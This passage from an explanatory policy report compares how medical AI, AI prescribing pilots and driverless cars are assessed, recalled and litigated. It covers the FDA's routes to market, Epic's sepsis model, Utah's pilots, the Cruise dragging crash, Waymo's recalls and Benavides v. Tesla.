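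Rechecks may be easier to introduce. National authorities monitor notified bodies and can suspend or withdraw their designation, but the AI Act does not require anyone to repeat a sample of their tests. It provides for periodic audits of providers but does not require surprise visits, although medical AI is still covered by the stricter device rules. An authority could keep a copy of each certified system and ask a second body to retest one in five. This should cost far less than sending technicians back to a factory.

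The AI Act does not say whether victims can sue a notified body. National courts would probably look to *Schmitt*, and French and German courts could again disagree. If a face-recognition company claimed to have tested its system on 50,000 labelled photographs but had records of only 5,000, the gap might be a warning sign. An assessor that saw both figures and did nothing would be in a similar position to TÜV in 2004.

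Victims gain little from the right to sue an assessor that cannot pay, so Article 31 requires notified bodies to carry "appropriate" liability insurance, unless their country accepts the liability or carries out the assessments itself. The article sets no minimum amount. The €40 million that the Aix court ordered could bankrupt a small AI testing company, and thousands of people might have claims against a company that wrongly certified a widely used system. But if insurers expected courts to hold assessors liable for every fault they missed, they might charge so much that few firms would enter the market. The French approach seems a reasonable compromise because it makes assessors pay for ignoring clear evidence, but not for every fraud by a client.

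Applicants rejected by a hiring tool would have no outside assessor to sue, because the provider assesses its own tool. Boeing's employees were at least accountable to the FAA before the 737 MAX could fly.

### Where the comparison breaks down

PIP's approved design specified the gel, so investigators could prove that the company had used a different one. The AI Act sets no comparable limit on gaps in shortlisting rates or on missed tumours. An assessor who approved a poor system could often defend the decision as a matter of judgement, and a second assessor might disagree in good faith.

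Software is easier to check than implants in one respect. An assessor can compare a digital fingerprint of the certified program with that of the program in use, which would reveal almost any substitution. But a company that runs the program on its own servers controls what the assessor sees. Authorised updates also change the fingerprint, so the assessor would have to find out what each update did. The FAA failed to do this when Boeing made MCAS stronger.

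An AI system's failures can also be harder to notice than a plane crash. Aviation authorities grounded the 737 MAX worldwide within days of the second crash, and investigators recovered the flight recorders. A hiring tool's mistakes are rarely this visible, so its assessor may never learn of them.

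## Medical AI in the United States: approval by a regulator

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), a government agency, assesses medical AI in the United States. Manufacturers pay it a fee but, unlike European device makers, can't switch to a more lenient assessor. The FDA has authorised AI devices since 1995 and its system is fully in force, while the EU's extra duties for AI in medical devices don't start until August 2028.

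In early September 2026, IntuitionLabs, a software company, counted 1,614 AI devices on the FDA's public list, which the FDA warns is incomplete. About 96% were authorised through 510(k), the quickest of the FDA's three main routes to market. The share was the same for the 1,430 devices authorised by the end of 2025, according to AuntMinnie's *Radiology dominates thirty years of FDA AI device approvals*.

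### Three routes to market

The FDA groups devices by risk. Class I covers simple products, such as bandages, and most products in this class need no review before sale. Class II covers moderate-risk products, including most software that reads scans. Class III covers products that keep people alive or could seriously injure them, such as pacemakers.

| Route | Which devices | What the company must show | AI devices listed |
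|---|---|---|---|
| 510(k) | Mostly class II, when a similar device is already on sale | The new device is "substantially equivalent" to the existing one | 1,553 |
| De Novo | New kinds of device with low or moderate risk | It is reasonably safe and effective, given controls that the FDA sets | 40 |
| Premarket approval | Class III | It is reasonably safe and effective, usually with clinical trials | At most 21 |

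If the company that makes the breast scan program wanted to sell it to American hospitals, it would probably use the 510(k) process, named after a section of the law, and compare the program with a similar one already on sale. The two are substantially equivalent if they have the same intended use and the new one is at least as safe and effective. The new program may use different technology, provided this doesn't raise different questions about safety or effectiveness.

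The company produces the evidence. For example, it might run the program on 1,000 old scans from patients it knows did or didn't have cancer, then send the FDA the results. The FDA's reviewers can question the methods and ask for more data, but they generally don't test the product themselves. A 510(k) application doesn't have to include a trial on new patients.

The De Novo route usually requires more evidence than 510(k). In 2018 the FDA used it to authorise IDx-DR, which checks photographs of the eye for damage caused by diabetes without needing a doctor to interpret them. Its maker had tested it on 900 patients at ten clinics, where it detected 87% of those with more than mild disease. Makers of later products can apply through 510(k), using a De Novo device as their comparison.

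A chain of such comparisons can gradually lower standards. If one program finds 90% of tumours, the FDA might accept a successor that finds 88%, then another that finds 86%. *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, an article from August 2026, warns that gaps in evidence can spread through these chains. The FDA's controls for a De Novo device limit this problem because later products of the same type must also meet them.

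There is a reasonable case against requiring a trial of patient outcomes for every device. A trial that measured deaths from breast cancer would take years, and the company would have replaced the software long before the trial ended. Testing a program on old scans can measure how many tumours it finds, but not whether radiologists look less carefully once they have it or whether finding more tumours helps patients live longer.

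### Approving updates in advance

A company normally needs a new FDA submission before it makes a significant change to a device. Under a predetermined change control plan, the FDA authorises specified future changes along with the original product. The company can release those updates without a new application for each one, as Ballard Spahr's *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices* explains. Ropes & Gray's *FDA Finalizes Guidance on Predetermined Change Control Plans* (2024) notes that such plans may be especially useful for AI designed to change over time. The FDA issued its guidance on the plans in December 2024 and a new version in August 2025.

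A plan has to describe each change, how the company will make and test it, and its benefits and risks. The maker of the breast scan program might plan to retrain it on images from new brands of scanner. The plan could require each new version to find at least 90% of the tumours in a test set of 200, without raising more false alarms than before. The company could not release a version that failed. It would need a new submission if it wanted the program to look for heart disease as well.

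The company runs these tests itself, and a version that is slightly too weak can pass by luck. A version that really finds 88% of tumours has about a 23% chance of finding at least 180 of the 200. If the company tried five such versions, each on fresh scans, the chance that at least one passed would be about 72%. A larger test set would reduce the problem, and so would requiring the company to report failed attempts.

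The EU's AI Act also requires no new assessment for planned changes, but an outside assessor reviews the plan only if the system itself needs outside assessment.

### Recalls after clearance

Cleared devices would rarely need recalls if clearance predicted safe performance perfectly. In the United States, recalling a device often means correcting it in place, for example with a software patch, rather than removing it.

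*Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Lee, Kramer and colleagues, 2025) matched 950 AI devices to the FDA's recall records. Sixty devices (6.3%) had at least one recall, for a total of 182 recalls. The most common cause was an error in diagnosis or measurement, with 109 recalls. About 43% of the recalls came within a year of clearance, roughly double the rate earlier research found for all 510(k) devices.

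Lee and colleagues also checked whether the FDA's public summaries reported any clinical validation, meaning a test on patients or on their past records. After adjusting for the type of company, medical specialty and period of clearance, they found the odds of a recall were 2.8 times as high for devices with no reported validation. The odds were 5.9 times as high for devices from companies listed on the stock market. Lee and colleagues suggest that investors may press these companies to launch early. Another possible reason is that their products are in more hospitals, so more people can notice a fault.

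A newer study supports the link between validation and recalls, but less strongly. Ren, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, followed 903 devices until August 2024. Companies had recalled 2.6% of the devices with a reported clinical study and 7.8% of those without one. But the recall rate was 12.1% for products that combined software with hardware and 2.1% for software alone, so product type might explain some of the gap.

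Ren and colleagues' statistical model adjusted for this and other differences. For a typical radiology device with no reported problems, it estimated a 4.9% chance of recall within a year without a clinical study and 3.7% with one. The first figure could plausibly be anywhere from 1.6% to 16.8%, a range much wider than the difference between the two estimates. The model may also understate the value of testing because it adjusted for problems that users reported after the sale. If poor testing causes those problems, the adjustment removes part of the effect of testing from the estimate.

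The two studies cover largely the same devices, so neither independently confirms the other. A reported study may also be poor evidence. *Generalizability of FDA-Approved AI-Enabled Medical Devices for Clinical Use*, which examined the same 903 devices in 2025, found clinical studies for 13 of the 43 recalled products, but design details for only four of those studies.

Many recalls involved problems that a test on old scans would probably miss. The most frequently reported problems among the recalled devices in Ren and colleagues' study concerned how people used the product, including in ways the manufacturer did not expect. Hospitals would have to watch for such problems after the device was introduced.

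Recalls also undercount failures, because somebody has to notice a fault first. A radiologist who overlooks a tumour that the software also missed may never learn of the mistake. A hospital can find out more by comparing the software's predictions with what later happened to its patients.

### Epic's sepsis model

Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021) at the University of Michigan made such a comparison with a tool that had never gone through FDA review. Epic, a large supplier of electronic health records, offered a model that predicted sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, and hundreds of American hospitals used it. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients* tested the model on 38,455 hospital stays.

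Wong and colleagues measured how often Epic's model gave a higher score to a patient who developed sepsis than to one who did not. Random guessing would achieve 50%. Epic had reported 76% to 83%, but they found 63%. At the alert threshold the hospital used, the model missed 1,709 of the 2,552 patients with sepsis, or 67%. It also raised alerts in 18% of all hospital stays, and only about one in eight of the patients flagged had sepsis.

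The alerts would have been most useful where doctors had not yet acted, but the model flagged only 183 patients with sepsis who had not received antibiotics in time, or 7% of all sepsis cases. A hospital with a lower alert threshold would have caught more cases, but it would also have had more false alarms.

One difficulty is that the model could learn from doctors' suspicions. If a doctor orders a blood test because a patient looks septic, that order enters the patient's record and can raise the score. In *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment* (2024), Kamran and colleagues counted only predictions made before doctors appeared to recognise the illness, and found that Epic's model did about as well as chance. The model would have looked much better if they had counted predictions from the whole hospital stay.

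Epic overhauled the model in 2022 and recommended that hospitals train it on their own patients' data before using it, according to the health news outlet STAT. In September 2022, the FDA issued guidance that treated software for detecting sepsis as a medical device. In April 2024 it authorised a sepsis tool from another company, Prenosis, through De Novo.

FDA review might have forced Epic to publish better evidence before hospitals adopted the model. It would not necessarily have shown how the model performed in Michigan, because the FDA would have relied mainly on Epic's own studies. Retraining on local data can help, but it makes each hospital's version slightly different, so a study at one hospital is weaker evidence about the others.

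### Which software the FDA reviews in 2026

Under the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016, some software that advises doctors is exempt from FDA review. To qualify, the software must not analyse medical images, and the doctor must be able to check the basis for its advice. A program that reads breast scans therefore needs FDA review, while one that lists treatment options from published guidelines may not need it.

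The FDA's 2022 guidance interpreted this exemption narrowly. A program that gave a doctor several options could qualify, but one that gave a single recommendation generally could not. But in January 2026, the FDA said it did not intend to enforce its requirements against software that gives a single recommendation, if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions. Companies had complained that the 2022 approach encouraged them to add unsuitable options to avoid review.

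The change makes sense for software whose reasoning a doctor can check. It is riskier for a model that combines hundreds of measurements into one answer, because a busy doctor may accept a plausible explanation. Sepsis alerts are a particularly poor fit for the exemption, since doctors often have little time to examine the evidence.

### When approval blocks a lawsuit

The FDA's choice of route also affects whether an injured patient can sue. American product liability is mostly state law, but the federal Medical Device Amendments of 1976 prohibit states from imposing safety requirements "different from, or in addition to" federal ones. The Supreme Court has had to decide when an injury lawsuit counts as such a requirement.

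Lora Lohr needed emergency surgery after her Medtronic pacemaker failed in 1990. The pacemaker had reached the market through 510(k). In *Medtronic v. Lohr* (1996), the Supreme Court let her lawsuit go ahead, because the FDA had compared the device with an older one without imposing specific requirements on its design. The Court noted that the FDA spent an average of 20 hours on a 510(k) review and 1,200 on a premarket approval.

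A Medtronic balloon catheter burst in Charles Riegel's artery during heart treatment in 1996. The FDA had given the catheter premarket approval, meaning that it had reviewed the design and Medtronic needed its permission to make changes that affected safety. In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), the Supreme Court held that this approval blocked claims that the company should have designed or labelled the catheter differently. Patients can still sue if a company broke the FDA's requirements and state law also makes it liable for doing so. Proving a violation is difficult when the company holds the relevant records.

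Suppose the breast scan program misses a tumour and the patient argues that the company should have trained it on more scans of dense tissue. If the program had 510(k) clearance, federal law would generally not block her claim. If it had premarket approval, she would probably lose unless the company had departed from what the FDA approved. For example, if the company had tested a faulty update on only 50 tumours when the change control plan required 200, she could argue that it had broken a federal requirement.

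The law is less settled for De Novo devices, because the Supreme Court has not decided whether the controls the FDA sets for them block lawsuits. But few AI devices have used this route, and almost all the rest have 510(k) clearance, so the makers of most FDA-authorised AI can still face injury lawsuits.

In Shavell's terms, premarket approval largely replaces liability with regulation, while 510(k) clearance combines the two. Giving more protection to companies that pass a stricter review is defensible, since juries may demand changes that would make a device worse for other patients. But the FDA approves a device on the evidence available at the time, and a company with little to fear from lawsuits has less reason to adopt a better design discovered later.

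### Maker, hospital and doctor

A patient harmed by medical AI may have claims against several parties. In *Understanding Liability Risk from Using Health Care Artificial Intelligence Tools*, Mello and Guha (2024) found few court decisions about AI and looked to older software cases for guidance.

The patient could sue the doctor for malpractice if a reasonably careful doctor would have caught the error. Following the software's advice is not a complete defence. If the tumour was plainly visible, a radiologist who accepted an "all clear" may be liable even though the software made the same mistake. A doctor who rejects a correct warning faces a similar risk, because the patient's lawyer can show the jury the software's warning.

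A hospital is usually liable for the negligence of its employees. It may also be negligent itself if it installs a program without checking it, fails to train staff or ignores signs that the program performs badly. After Wong and colleagues published their study, a hospital that kept using the same version of Epic's model without checking local results would have found it harder to argue that it could not have known of the risk.

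A claim against the maker may rely on a defective design, an inadequate warning or negligence. American courts have disagreed about whether software is a product for this purpose, a question that the EU's new directive settles. The maker may argue that it had to warn only the doctor, who should have used independent judgement. The maker's contract with the hospital may also require the hospital to cover the maker's legal costs. Such a contract cannot remove the patient's claim, but it can shift the final bill to the hospital.

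Suppose a jury awards a patient $1 million and finds the maker 50% at fault, the hospital 30% and the doctor 20%. In some states the patient can collect the full amount from any of them, while in others each pays only its own share. If premarket approval protects the maker from liability, a state of the second kind that still assigns the maker 50% of the fault would leave the patient with $500,000. A rule intended to respect the FDA's judgement can therefore also reduce what a patient receives from a case against a hospital.

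### Utah's prescribing pilots

Utah is testing whether AI can take over a task that normally requires a doctor. Its Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy can temporarily waive state rules for a company if the relevant regulator agrees. In return, the company accepts limits on what the AI may do and reports its results to the state.

The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) sets the terms for the first pilot, for which the parties signed an agreement in October 2025. Doctronic's chatbot checks the patient's identity and existing prescription, asks about side effects and other medicines, and decides whether to renew the prescription. It can't start a new drug, change a dose or renew controlled substances such as opioids.

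Utah later approved a pilot by Legion Health for some psychiatric medicines. ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) describes a third pilot, run by Nolla Health, which goes further by letting an AI issue first prescriptions. That pilot covers only mild or moderate acne in adults, and only treatments applied to the skin. In all three pilots, doctors' checks become lighter in stages.

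| Company | Doctor approves each prescription first | Doctor reviews each one afterwards | Later checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doctronic, original terms | First 250 patients | Next 1,000 patients | 5–10% of renewals each month |
| Legion Health | First 250 requests | Next 1,000 requests | A continuing sample |
| Nolla Health | First 100 patients | 500 patients | A weekly sample |

Doctronic's agreement lists what the company must measure, including how often doctors agree with the AI, but sets no pass mark. Legion must reach more than 98% agreement in its first stage and 99% in its second, according to TechRepublic's *Utah Lets an AI Chatbot Renew Some Psychiatric Prescriptions in New Pilot*. For pilots that start new treatment, such as Nolla's, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions* gives a threshold of 95% and requires that the AI never fail to stop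 when a safety rule says it must.

An AI that usually agrees with doctors can still make rare, dangerous mistakes. If it handles 250 renewals without a dangerous mistake, its true rate of such mistakes could still be as high as 1.2%, or 120 in 10,000, at the usual 95% confidence level. After 1,250 renewals without a dangerous mistake, that upper limit falls to about 0.24%, or 24 in 10,000. A doctor who sees the AI's answer first may also agree too readily, so agreement would be stronger evidence if the doctor decided independently.

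Doctronic's list originally contained 192 drugs, from vitamins to blood thinners, so 250 easy renewals would provide little evidence about the dangerous ones. Utah has since required each group of drugs to reach 250 prescriptions before that group can move to the second stage. It also removed the heart drug flecainide and the headache medicine butalbital from the list.

These changes followed criticism from doctors, although Utah has not said which objections prompted them. In April 2026, the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) called for the immediate suspension of the Doctronic pilot, which it had learned of only after launch. The board argued that every refill requires clinical judgement, and that patients who keep renewing prescriptions without a proper assessment may stay on unsuitable medicine for months or years.

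The state refused the next day. The Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026) replied that several medical professionals had reviewed the plan before launch and that a doctor was still approving every renewal. This answered the immediate safety concern well, but not the board's complaint that nobody had consulted it. The board now has a working group that examines new proposals.

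Early results were mildly encouraging. After about three months, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* reported no serious safety incidents, and Doctronic rated its disagreements with doctors as posing at most minor-to-moderate risk. Outside testers who tried to trick the system found possible weaknesses. The office did not yet have robust evidence that patients benefited. A later State of Utah presentation said that doctors agreed with the AI as often as they agreed with each other, and that the state had started an independent evaluation.

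Patients keep their right to sue if something goes wrong. Each prescription carries a licensed doctor's name, and the company must have malpractice insurance that covers AI or set aside its own money. But under Doctronic's agreement, the state's licensing division will not discipline a doctor merely for being the named prescriber and relying on the AI, if the doctor had no direct contact with the patient. A patient might therefore win damages over a renewal without the doctor being disciplined for it.

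In pilots like Nolla's, a severe injury must be reported to the state within 24 hours, and it returns the system to full review by doctors. This automatic response is stronger than a product recall because the AI stops acting independently before investigators have established the cause. The response still depends on someone connecting the injury to the prescription.

Utah cannot waive federal law. Sara Gerke, a law professor at the University of Illinois, told ASCO AI in Oncology that Nolla's system might be a medical device in need of FDA review, and questioned whether anyone other than a licensed human can prescribe. Utah says its agreements do not interfere with the FDA's authority. *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (Associated Press, 2026) reported in July that the FDA had signalled it did not plan to intervene in the refill programme. That leaves the state as the main assessor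 of a system that companies could later try to sell nationwide.

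## Driverless cars: the Cruise crash and the permit system

On the night of 2 October 2023, a driverless taxi in San Francisco ran over a pedestrian, stopped, and then dragged her about 20 feet. She survived with serious injuries. The car belonged to Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary with permits to carry paying passengers without a driver. Much of what outsiders know about the crash comes from two investigations that Cruise commissioned, one by a law firm and one by the engineering consultancy Exponent.

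### What the car detected and did

The robotaxi and a Nissan with a human driver were waiting side by side at a red light. After the light turned green, a woman began to cross on the far side of the junction, against the pedestrian signal. She crossed the robotaxi's lane, then stopped in the Nissan's lane because oncoming traffic blocked her way. The Nissan's driver hit her, throwing her into the robotaxi's path, and fled. *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (Koopman, 2024) combined the timelines from the two investigations.

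| Seconds from the robotaxi's impact | What happened |
|---|---|
| −7.7 | The software predicts that the woman will cross its lane, and the car keeps accelerating |
| −4.8 | Her predicted path and the Nissan's meet, but the software does not consider a collision between them |
| −2.9 | The Nissan hits her |
| −2.0 | The software loses track of her |
| −0.78 | She enters the robotaxi's lane, about 21 feet ahead |
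| −0.25 | The software sends commands to steer and brake |
| 0 | The robotaxi hits her at 18.6 mph |
| 1.78 | It stops, with her underneath |
| 1.83 | It starts to pull over, dragging her |
| 8.8 | It stops for good |

The car would have avoided the pedestrian if it had braked as soon as she entered the lane. Earlier, while she was walking across its lane, it had more than doubled its speed because the software predicted that she would be out of the way by the time it arrived. Koopman considers this inconsistent with California's traffic law, which requires drivers to take care and slow down for a pedestrian in a crosswalk.

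The car dragged the woman because of a feature meant to improve safety. Cruise's cars automatically pulled out of traffic after some collisions and stayed put after others. The software classified this crash as a side impact, so the car pulled over. A side camera showed the woman's legs throughout, but the software did not recognise them. Cruise's remote assistants in Arizona connected within five seconds, but the car was already moving. The car stopped early only because a wheel was slipping against her body. Otherwise it might have dragged her up to 100 feet.

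Exponent found no broken hardware or software, so the car would have passed a check for malfunctions. It conceded that an attentive human driver would have noticed an impact and investigated before driving on. Koopman argues that the car should have waited for the remote assistants. He suspects that Cruise was reluctant to let its cars sit still because stranded robotaxis had repeatedly blocked traffic and drawn public criticism.

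### What Cruise told the regulators

By the time Cruise briefed officials the next day, more than 100 of its employees, including the chief executive, knew about the dragging. City officials saw the full video and discussed the dragging with the company, but journalists saw a version that ended at impact. California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), which issues permits for driverless cars, said that Cruise did not tell it about the dragging and that it found out from another agency.

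The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal regulator, also got an incomplete account. According to *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation*, from the U.S. Attorney's Office, Cruise's staff tried to show NHTSA the video in an online meeting, but the part showing the dragging did not play, and nobody described it. That afternoon Cruise filed a written report that omitted the dragging, although the form required details of what happened after the crash. Cruise gave NHTSA the full video the same day, but did not correct the report or mention the dragging in a follow-up ten days after the crash.

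The DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October, and Cruise paused its driverless fleet nationwide two days later. In early November it recalled the software in 950 vehicles. Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2023) estimated that the fault could cause another collision with a risk of serious injury once every 10 million to 100 million miles. The chief executive resigned, and Cruise later cut its workforce by 24%.

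Compensation and penalties followed in 2024. Fortune (2024), citing a person with knowledge of the matter, reported that Cruise had settled with the pedestrian for between $8 million and $12 million. The California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC), which regulates paid rides, imposed its maximum penalty of $112,500, or $7,500 for each of the 15 days Cruise withheld information (Claims Journal, 2024). NHTSA then obtained a $1.5 million penalty and at least two years of extra reporting, including summaries of important software updates. In November, Cruise admitted the criminal charge of filing a false report and agreed to pay a $500,000 fine. Prosecutors agreed to suspend the case for three years if Cruise kept to the terms.

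These penalties total about $2.1 million, all for what Cruise reported or failed to report. No regulator fined it for how the car drove. Losing its permits hurt the company far more than the fines, and Koopman thinks the lack of disclosure, rather than the crash, was arguably the main reason it had to shut down its operations. Cruise had returned some cars to the road with human drivers when General Motors announced in December 2024 that it would stop funding the robotaxi business, citing the cost of expanding it and growing competition.

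### Who had judged the car safe

American carmakers certify that their own vehicles meet federal standards, which cover things such as brakes, seat belts and crash protection. Unlike the FAA with aircraft, NHTSA does not approve a model before sale. It can test vehicles afterwards, investigate defects and order a recall if the company won't start one itself. When Cruise was operating, no federal standard set a minimum for how well software must drive.

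California also requires permits. A company first tests its cars with a safety driver, then without one, and then applies to the Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) to deploy them. It needs separate permission from the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC) to charge for rides. The CPUC's *Resolution TL-19137* (2022) let Cruise carry paying passengers on selected San Francisco streets between 10 p.m. and 6 a.m. On 10 August 2023, the commission allowed fares at any time of day (CPUC, 2023). A week later, a Cruise car collided with a fire engine, injuring a passenger, and the DMV asked Cruise to halve its fleet.

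Staged permits, like Utah's trials of AI prescribing, limit the harm a bad system can do while officials learn about it. But Cruise's permits did not involve an independent assessment of its software. Under the rules of the time, a manufacturer had to summarise its testing and certify that it was satisfied its cars were safe. The DMV reviewed the application but did not test the software. Cruise was therefore the main assessor of its own product, much like the maker of a hiring tool under the EU's AI Act.

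### Can miles driven prove safety?

California tightened its rules on 28 April 2026. According to the California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026), a company must now drive 50,000 test miles in each phase before it moves to the next, or 500,000 for heavy vehicles.

Driving 50,000 miles is enough to reveal that a car regularly runs red lights, but it would almost certainly have missed Cruise's fault. If the fault causes a dangerous collision once every 10 million miles, the chance of seeing one in 50,000 miles is about 1 in 200. At once every 100 million miles, it is 1 in 2,000. Yet if each of Cruise's 950 cars drove 50,000 miles a year, the fleet would average between one such collision every two years and almost five a year.

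Proving that robotaxis kill fewer people per mile than human drivers do takes even more driving. In the United States, roughly one person dies for every 80 million miles driven. If a robotaxi fleet had the same death rate, the chance that it would drive n million miles without a death is e^(−n/80), which falls to 5% at about 240 million miles. So a company would need about 240 million miles without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that its cars are less deadly than the average driver. If one person died, it would need about 380 million.

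A fleet of 1,000 cars driving 50,000 miles each per year would take almost five years to cover 240 million miles. By then the company would have updated the software many times, and somebody would have to decide whether miles driven by an old version still count.

Injuries are much more common than deaths, so companies can measure them sooner. Waymo, the robotaxi company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, says its cars have 12 times fewer injury crashes involving pedestrians than human drivers. The comparison is fair only if the human drivers used similar roads and the count includes crashes they never reported. A good average can also hide a specific fault. Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025) shows that Waymo's safety chief cited that figure while announcing that its cars had been passing stopped school buses.

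### Safety cases

Since test miles can't settle whether a driverless car is safe, California now also requires a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use in a particular environment. The company starts with a broad claim and divides it into narrower ones until it can test each one.

A robotaxi company might claim that its car will not make an injury worse after a crash. To support this, it could try to show that the car detects every collision with a person, locates that person before it moves again, and stays still if it is unsure. It could test the second point by placing dummies around and under the car. Cruise's software would probably have failed this test, because the car's body blocked its laser sensors' view of where the woman was.

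A safety case can include a claim only if somebody thinks of it. When investigators asked about tracking a pedestrian through a crash like this one, Cruise's staff used phrases such as "insane hypothetical". If the same people had written a safety case, they might have left the scenario out, and the document could still have looked thorough. Koopman therefore warns against letting developers' sense of what is reasonable override methodical safety analysis. The DMV now has an argument to examine instead of a bare assurance, but it needs reviewers who can notice missing claims.

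Several of the other changes in California deal with what happens on the road:

- Police can issue a formal notice to the company when its car breaks a traffic law.
- The company must answer calls from emergency crews within 30 seconds and direct its cars out of an emergency zone within two minutes of an order.
- It must report more about collisions, system failures and hard braking.
- The DMV can restrict a fleet's size, speed or location, or the weather in which it operates.

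The last power lets the DMV act without suspending a permit. Some of the new provisions take effect in stages. Covington's *California's New AV Rules Open Door to Heavy-Duty Deployment* (2026) notes that the new rules leave the CPUC's separate requirements for robotaxis unchanged.

### The UN regulation

A United Nations forum on vehicle rules adopted a more demanding version of this approach in June 2026. Its Regulation No. 185 covers automated driving systems in cars, buses and lorries (GlobalAutoRegs, 2026). Many countries outside the United States require an authority to approve each type of vehicle before sale, and the regulation sets out what the manufacturer must show to get that approval.

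An audit first examines the manufacturer's safety management system, its procedures for finding and controlling risks from design until the vehicles are retired. The manufacturer must then present a safety case supported by simulations, track tests and driving on real roads. According to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026), the manufacturer must also show that its simulations are credible, record safety data in each vehicle, and keep monitoring and reporting performance after approval. A GlobalAutoRegs report on the draft rules describes them as relying more on these elements than on strict pass-or-fail tests.

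A fixed set of tests would be easier to enforce, but a company could tune its software to pass them. The UN approach can cover situations that no test designer anticipated, although it leaves more to the assessor's judgement.

The system must meet the standard of a "competent and careful human driver", according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE GRVA adopts draft global regulation on Automated Driving Systems*. Cruise's pullover fell short of this by Exponent's own account. The earlier part of the crash is harder to judge. Koopman points out that Exponent changed its basis for comparison. It accepted the car's acceleration towards the woman because the software could predict her path, then partly excused the late braking because no human could have reacted so quickly. An assessor would have to set the comparison in advance, or a company could choose whichever one suited it at each moment.

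UN News expected the regulation to enter into force within about a month. But the treaty behind it normally gives countries six months to object after the UN notifies them, so early 2027 seems more likely. The forum also prepared a parallel text for countries outside that treaty, such as the United States. This text takes effect only through each country's own rulemaking, according to Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026). If the United States adopted it without changing its wider system, manufacturers would still certify their own vehicles.

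### Repairing a whole fleet

Waymo's school-bus recall shows why approval before release is not enough for software that keeps changing. Its cars had long had features to avoid blocking buses and other priority vehicles. In August 2025, Waymo released an update that changed how the software predicted the behavior of other road users. Afterward, cars waiting behind a stopped school bus sometimes calculated that they were in the way and drove on while the bus still had its stop arm out and children might be crossing the road.

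According to Waymo's account in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), the update reached most of the fleet in mid-September, and the first known violation occurred on 22 September. Waymo's engineers found the cause in October, and the company installed a correction in all 3,067 affected cars between 5 and 17 November. Its safety board decided on 2 December to conduct a recall, more than two weeks after the repair was complete. Police had issued 12 citations, and no collisions had occurred.

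A conventional recall can take months because owners have to bring in their cars. Waymo owns its fleet and could repair every car within two weeks, but an equally quick update had spread the fault. The recall was still useful after the repair because it put the fault on public record and gave NHTSA something to investigate. Waymo reported that the fix had passed validation but gave no test results, so outsiders could not tell from the report how well it worked.

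A company's first fix can also be too narrow. In April 2026, Waymo's cars drove past signs into closed freeway construction zones in Phoenix. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had made operational changes, but on 18 May seven of its cars drove between cones into construction lanes near San Francisco. It restricted freeway driving again and updated 3,871 vehicles in June, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026).

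### When a driver shares the blame

A robotaxi has no driver to sue, but many more cars have driver assistance, which steers and controls speed while a person is responsible for watching the road. In *Benavides v. Tesla*, a jury had to decide how to divide the blame when both the person and the system failed.

On 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S on Autopilot in Key Largo, Florida, when he dropped his phone and bent down to look for it. The car went through a junction at about 62 mph and hit a parked SUV. The crash killed Naibel Benavides Leon and badly injured Dillon Angulo, who were standing beside the SUV.

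Tesla blamed McGee, whose foot on the accelerator had overridden Autopilot's control of the speed. The plaintiffs argued that Tesla let people use Autopilot on roads it was not designed for and did too little to keep them attentive. The judge found enough evidence of a design defect for a jury to decide. Marquette Law School's *Tesla to Face Jury Trial over Autopilot Defects* notes that blaming the driver had worked in an earlier trial, where the plaintiff was a driver who had been drinking. Benavides and Angulo, by contrast, had neither agreed to use Autopilot nor ignored its warnings.

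In August 2025, the jury found McGee 67% responsible and Tesla 33%. It valued the victims' losses at about $129 million. Florida law generally makes each party pay only its own share, so Tesla owed $42.6 million in compensation, plus $200 million in punitive damages, which are meant to punish the defendant. Claims Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026) reports that the trial judge refused to set the verdict aside.

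Tesla appealed, and in July 2026 the attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia asked the appeals court to throw out the judgment or at least limit punitive damages to three times the compensation. Florida's attorney general led the request, according to Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla's $243M Autopilot crash verdict*. The limit would cut Tesla's total bill from about $243 million to $170 million. Business groups also objected that the verdict could require carmakers to add safety features that are not standard in the industry. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Benavides v. Tesla, Inc* (2026) still listed the appeal as pending in August.

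Self-certification did not protect Tesla from this lawsuit. Federal law generally lets injured people sue even when a vehicle meets every federal standard, whereas premarket approval of a medical device blocks many claims against its maker. But the plaintiffs needed experts and a long fight over evidence to win, and the verdict came more than six years after the crash.

### Britain's answer: a company that answers for the driving

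The UK's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 tries to settle who is responsible before a crash happens. The government will authorise vehicles that can safely drive themselves, and each must have an "authorised self-driving entity", usually the carmaker or software developer. JD Supra's *Robotaxis, ADAS and the regulatory framework for self-driving vehicles in Great Britain* explains that this company must have a good reputation and sound finances, and ensure that the vehicle continues to meet the self-driving test. The Act's safety principles must aim for vehicles at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers.

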